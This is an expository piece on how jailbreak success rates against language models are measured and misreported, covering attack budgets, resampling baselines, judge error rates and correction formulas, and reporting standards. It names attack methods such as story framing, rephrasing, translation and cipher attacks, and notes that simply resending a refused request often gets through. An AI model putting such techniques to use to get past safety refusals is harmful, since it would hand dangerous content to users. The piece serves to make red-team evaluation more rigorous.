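Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna 7B by changing their budgets. One attack wraps the request in a story and the other rephrases it repeatedly. At first, the story attack had one response per request and rephrasing had up to 25, spread over five separate searches. Rephrasing led by 64 percent to 32. When each attack had at most five responses, the story attack led by 66 percent to 16. Rephrasing had also gone from five searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points,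 so it's unclear how much of the change came from having fewer responses. Still, in equal-budget tests, He and colleagues found that success curves often cross as the budget grows, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another.

### Resending the request as a baseline

Resending a refused request sometimes works, so an attack with k attempts should succeed more often than the unchanged request sent k times. Many papers instead compare it with the unchanged request sent once.

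Chouldechova and colleagues tried the fairer comparison on 160 requests from a large study by Junjie Chu and colleagues. In that study, 31 percent of the unchanged requests got through to Llama 2 7B on a single attempt, while the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88 percent with about 50 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unchanged request 50 times, 83 percent got through. They used a different judge, so the five-point gap means little. They also set the model's *temperature* (how randomly it picks words) to 2.0, far above the default of 0.8 in Ollama, a program for running open models. Even so, 83 percent is well above the results for most of the other jailbreaks in the study, which stayed below 60 percent.

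Temperature can change ASR@k without changing ASR@1. On Llama 2 13B, ASR@1 stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically no chance of success to a slight one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues used Ollama's default temperature when they resent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B. The judge that found successes for half of the requests was a Qwen3 model, and the other two judges gave higher rates:

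| Judge | One response | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check, which accepts any reply without a refusal phrase | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 model, which rates how specific and convincing the answer is | 0% | 50% |
| Informal check by a person | – | about 42% |

As scored by the Qwen3 judge, none of the eight attacks in the study got more than 30 percent of these requests past the same model. The attacks had at most 25 responses per request, so this isn't an equal comparison either. But a ninth attack that succeeded on 45 percent of requests in 100 attempts would look impressive next to a baseline of zero, even though an attacker would do better by sending the plain request repeatedly.

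Both studies used small, old models, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems. But tests of any model that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers need the same baseline.

### How the judge's errors change a rate

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, results differed most between judges for an attack that translates the request into a less common language. Across three models, it had the highest success rate of any attack under the keyword check, at 144 of 150 requests (96.0 percent), and the lowest under the Qwen3 judge, at 4 of 150 (2.7 percent). The researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help the attacker.

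Keyword checks are crude. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), three experts labelled 100 responses. A keyword check wrongly counted 53.2 percent of the unsuccessful ones as successful, compared with 4.8 percent for a GPT-4 judge. More advanced judges can still disagree. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newly released judges gave success rates that differed by about 30 percent for the same models.

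The effect of these errors depends on the true success rate, α. Let TPR be the share of real bypasses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. For single responses,

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50 percent. The judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each system, but its mistakes are of different kinds. The error rates in this table follow from the figures they give:

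| System | True rate | Bypasses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

System B appears 14 points easier to break only because the judge flags its responses more readily.

If the judge had the same error rates on both systems, the measured gap would be

(TPR − FPR) × (α for one system − α for the other).

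A judge that does better than chance would then shrink the gap but could not reverse it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* relies on this reasoning when it argues that its judges' biases leave the gaps between models intact because the same five judges scored every model. But the same judge can make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

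The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also rechecked the models' ranking at every threshold, from one judge's vote to all five. This guards against a panel that is too strict or too lenient, but not against mistakes the judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judges could agree almost unanimously on the responses to a request and still contradict the human labels. Those judges were older, specialised models, so the five newer judges may share fewer mistakes.

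A judge's unequal errors affect some comparisons more than others. According to Timm and colleagues, the judge behind FAR.AI's ranking missed 23.0 percent of the real jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and 24.7 percent of those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so misses barely affect the comparison between the two. But it missed 33 percent in biology and 11.4 percent in cyber. If the true bypass rate were 50 percent in both fields, the bypasses the judge caught would give a rate of about 34 percent in biology and 44 percent in cyber, which a reader could easily mistake for better protection in biology.

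Comparing a system with itself can cancel some of the judge's error. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sends each request with and without a jailbreak and has the same judge score both responses. Across eight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1 to 18.7 percent. A constant rate of false alarms would not cause such a rise, but jailbreaks can also change the style of a response, which can change the judge's error rate. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4 percent of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. The second rate can't apply to the whole test, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9 percent of all responses, more than it did. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than average, so these error rates can't be used to correct the published results.

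### Correcting for a known error rate

With suitable labels, testers can undo the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula in reverse:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. Both give the true rate of 50 percent.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the error rates are themselves estimates. If people label 100 real bypasses and 100 harmless responses from each system, the 95 percent interval for each corrected rate extends about 9 points either way, however many responses the judge scores. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), this correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are almost useless, while another method gave intervals 35 to 44 points wide. But skipping the correction was worse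 when the judge was badly biased, because the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value.

The formula allows the labelled sample to have a different share of bypasses from the test. But the error rates must be the same in both, so the labels should come from the same system and attack as the test.

### Why false alarms grow with the number of attempts

The formula above covers single responses. With ASR@k, every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false bypass in k harmless responses follows the same formula as for real bypasses:

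1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Harmless responses flagged (f) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.4% | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| 3.9% | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |

The two lower rows use error rates from real tests. Biroli examined the 20 requests that were hardest to get past a Qwen model and found that almost everything the judge flagged was a false alarm. These false alarms occurred in about 1.4 percent of replies. At that rate, about three quarters of the requests would appear to have got through after 100 replies each.

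The 3.9 percent comes from *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), which compared six published judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best judge, JADES, wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of the unsuccessful responses in one set and 3.9 percent in the other. Its developers also built the first set, which may have favoured it, but it performed best on both. Another judge classified 85.5 percent of the second set correctly, but flagging nothing would have been correct for 78 percent, and more than a third of the responses this judge flagged were false alarms.

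If a judge's errors are concentrated on a few requests, fewer requests will have a false bypass than the table shows. A judge that errs on 10 percent of the responses to one request in ten, and never on the others, still has an average error rate of 1 percent. But after 100 attempts per request, only about 10 percent of requests would have a false bypass, compared with 63 percent if the errors were spread evenly.

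False alarms matter most for strong safeguards, because real bypasses of them are rare. Suppose attempts succeed 0.1 percent of the time against one safeguard and 0.01 percent against another, and the judge catches 80 percent of bypasses and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses. The true ASR@100 is 9.5 percent for the weaker safeguard and 1.0 percent for the stronger one, but false alarms raise the measured figures to 66 and 64 percent, which hides most of the difference.

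Using a Qwen3 judge, Nguyen and colleagues measured a 50 percent bypass rate after 100 responses. Even with no real bypasses, the judge could produce that figure by wrongly flagging only 0.7 percent of responses. Their informal reading suggests that most of the bypasses were real, but they did not test the judge against independent labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how false alarms can favour attacks that make many attempts. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they confirmed only 1,437, or 22 percent, although the paper prints the figure as 78 percent. In one comparison, an attack that makes random changes to the text had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. Hughes and colleagues' results for this attack are less affected by false alarms, because people checked every flagged reply.

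The correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirm. This lowers the rate too much when a request has several flagged responses, since one real bypass is enough to count as a success, and it leaves out bypasses that the judge missed. The paper's practical advice is better. It recommends that testers continue after the first flagged response and collect several for each request, so that people can check whether any of them is real.

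The paper's title refers to its finding that judges did little better than chance. That finding comes from a sample of responses that one judge had already rated harmful, rightly or wrongly, balanced between harmful and harmless. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of a normal test, so a judge's accuracy over a whole test should be higher.

### Requests that are not harmful

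Even with a perfect judge, a success rate doesn't measure jailbreak resistance if the requests are harmless. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the "political activities" category against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several asked only whether the model *could* help with a campaign and gave it nothing to write. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80 percent in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as if the models were ignoring a ban. The 83 percent for resending unchanged requests comes from the same 160 requests, so it partly measures willingness to answer harmless questions.

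Comparisons between categories are also unreliable because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A model may do worse on hate speech than on fraud simply because the hate speech requests in the test set are subtler. Rates for two categories are comparable if both sets are samples of what users really send. The difference then shows which kind of harmful answer the system gives more often in practice, but not which kind it is inherently worse at refusing.

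Published rates can also be hard to repeat because papers use different requests, models and judges. The MLCommons team couldn't reproduce some of them. It points out that one paper may count any reply without a refusal as a success while another requires an answer that achieves the harmful goal, and that newer models may resist old attacks. Reproduction works better when the setup stays close to the original. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) used AI coding agents to rebuild published attacks, and 16 scored higher than in the original papers and 14 lower. The average size of the difference was 5.7 points, but individual results ranged from 16 points below the original to 20 points above. A five-point lead between attacks in two papers is therefore weak evidence that one is stronger.

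### Results over many attack settings

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* calls on researchers to publish results for every version of an attack they try, along with two summary figures. *Variant sensitivity* is the gap between the best and the mean success rate, divided by the best. *Union coverage* is the share of requests that at least one version gets through. The table shows results for two attacks, one that refines its input and one that teaches the model a code for writing the request:

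| Attack and model | Versions | Best | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 40% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Refinement, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 52% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Code, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 3% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Llama, the best single version of the code attack works on fewer than half of the requests for which at least one version works. Publishing the full results takes little extra work, because researchers usually run several versions anyway.

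Trying 36 versions takes at least 36 attempts per request, so the fair comparison is with the best version tried 36 times, which the paper doesn't report. Variant sensitivity depends on which versions the researchers include. On Mistral, most versions of the code attack hardly ever worked. Keeping only the six versions from the most successful row of the results raises the mean from 16 to 66 percent and lowers the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.19 for the same attack.

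Those six versions also show why a baseline is necessary. By the paper's definition, the code in these versions leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request reaches the model in plain text. The versions differ only in how many examples come before the request. Much of the attack's success on Mistral may therefore be unrelated to the code, and a test of the plain request with the same number of attempts would have shown how much.

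### What a report needs to state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously, and that readers can rarely correct a faulty comparison unless the testers logged their data in detail. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every input and response in order, along with the result for each request.

Results for each request can also change the conclusion about two systems, even when their overall success rates stay the same. Suppose 20 of 50 requests (40 percent) get past system A and 14 of the same 50 (28 percent) get past system B. If all 14 are among the 20, the systems differ on six requests, all of which get past A alone. Chance would produce a split this one-sided only about 3 percent of the time. If only four requests get past both systems, 16 get past A alone and 10 get past B alone, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about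 a third of the time.

To let others compare its figures, a report should state:

- The requests, including their text or identifiers, how the testers chose them, and which rule makes an answer harmful.
- The judge's version, instructions and pass mark, and its rates of missed bypasses and false alarms for each system and attack.
- The number of attempts, k, with success rates at several values of k, the same figures for unchanged requests, and a separate count of calls to helper models.
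- The stopping rule, including whether work on a request ended at the first flagged response and whether a person checked that response.
- Resets, meaning whether each attempt began a new conversation, and whether the attacker could continue after a ban that would have closed a real account.
- The sampling settings, such as temperature, the maximum length of a response, and whether the model's reasoning was on.
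- The attacker's access to the model's parameters, its filters' verdicts and the judge's scores, and whether the attacker tuned the attack on the same requests or the same system.
- The safeguards that were active and their version, since a test of a model's trained refusals doesn't measure a product that also has filters.
- The share of harmless requests that the system refuses under the same settings.
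- An interval that covers both the limited number of requests and the judge's errors. With 50 requests, a rate of 50 percent is uncertain by about 14 points either way before anyone considers the judge. MLCommons withholds its results for each system by type of harm because it can't yet calculate an interval that includes the judge's errors.
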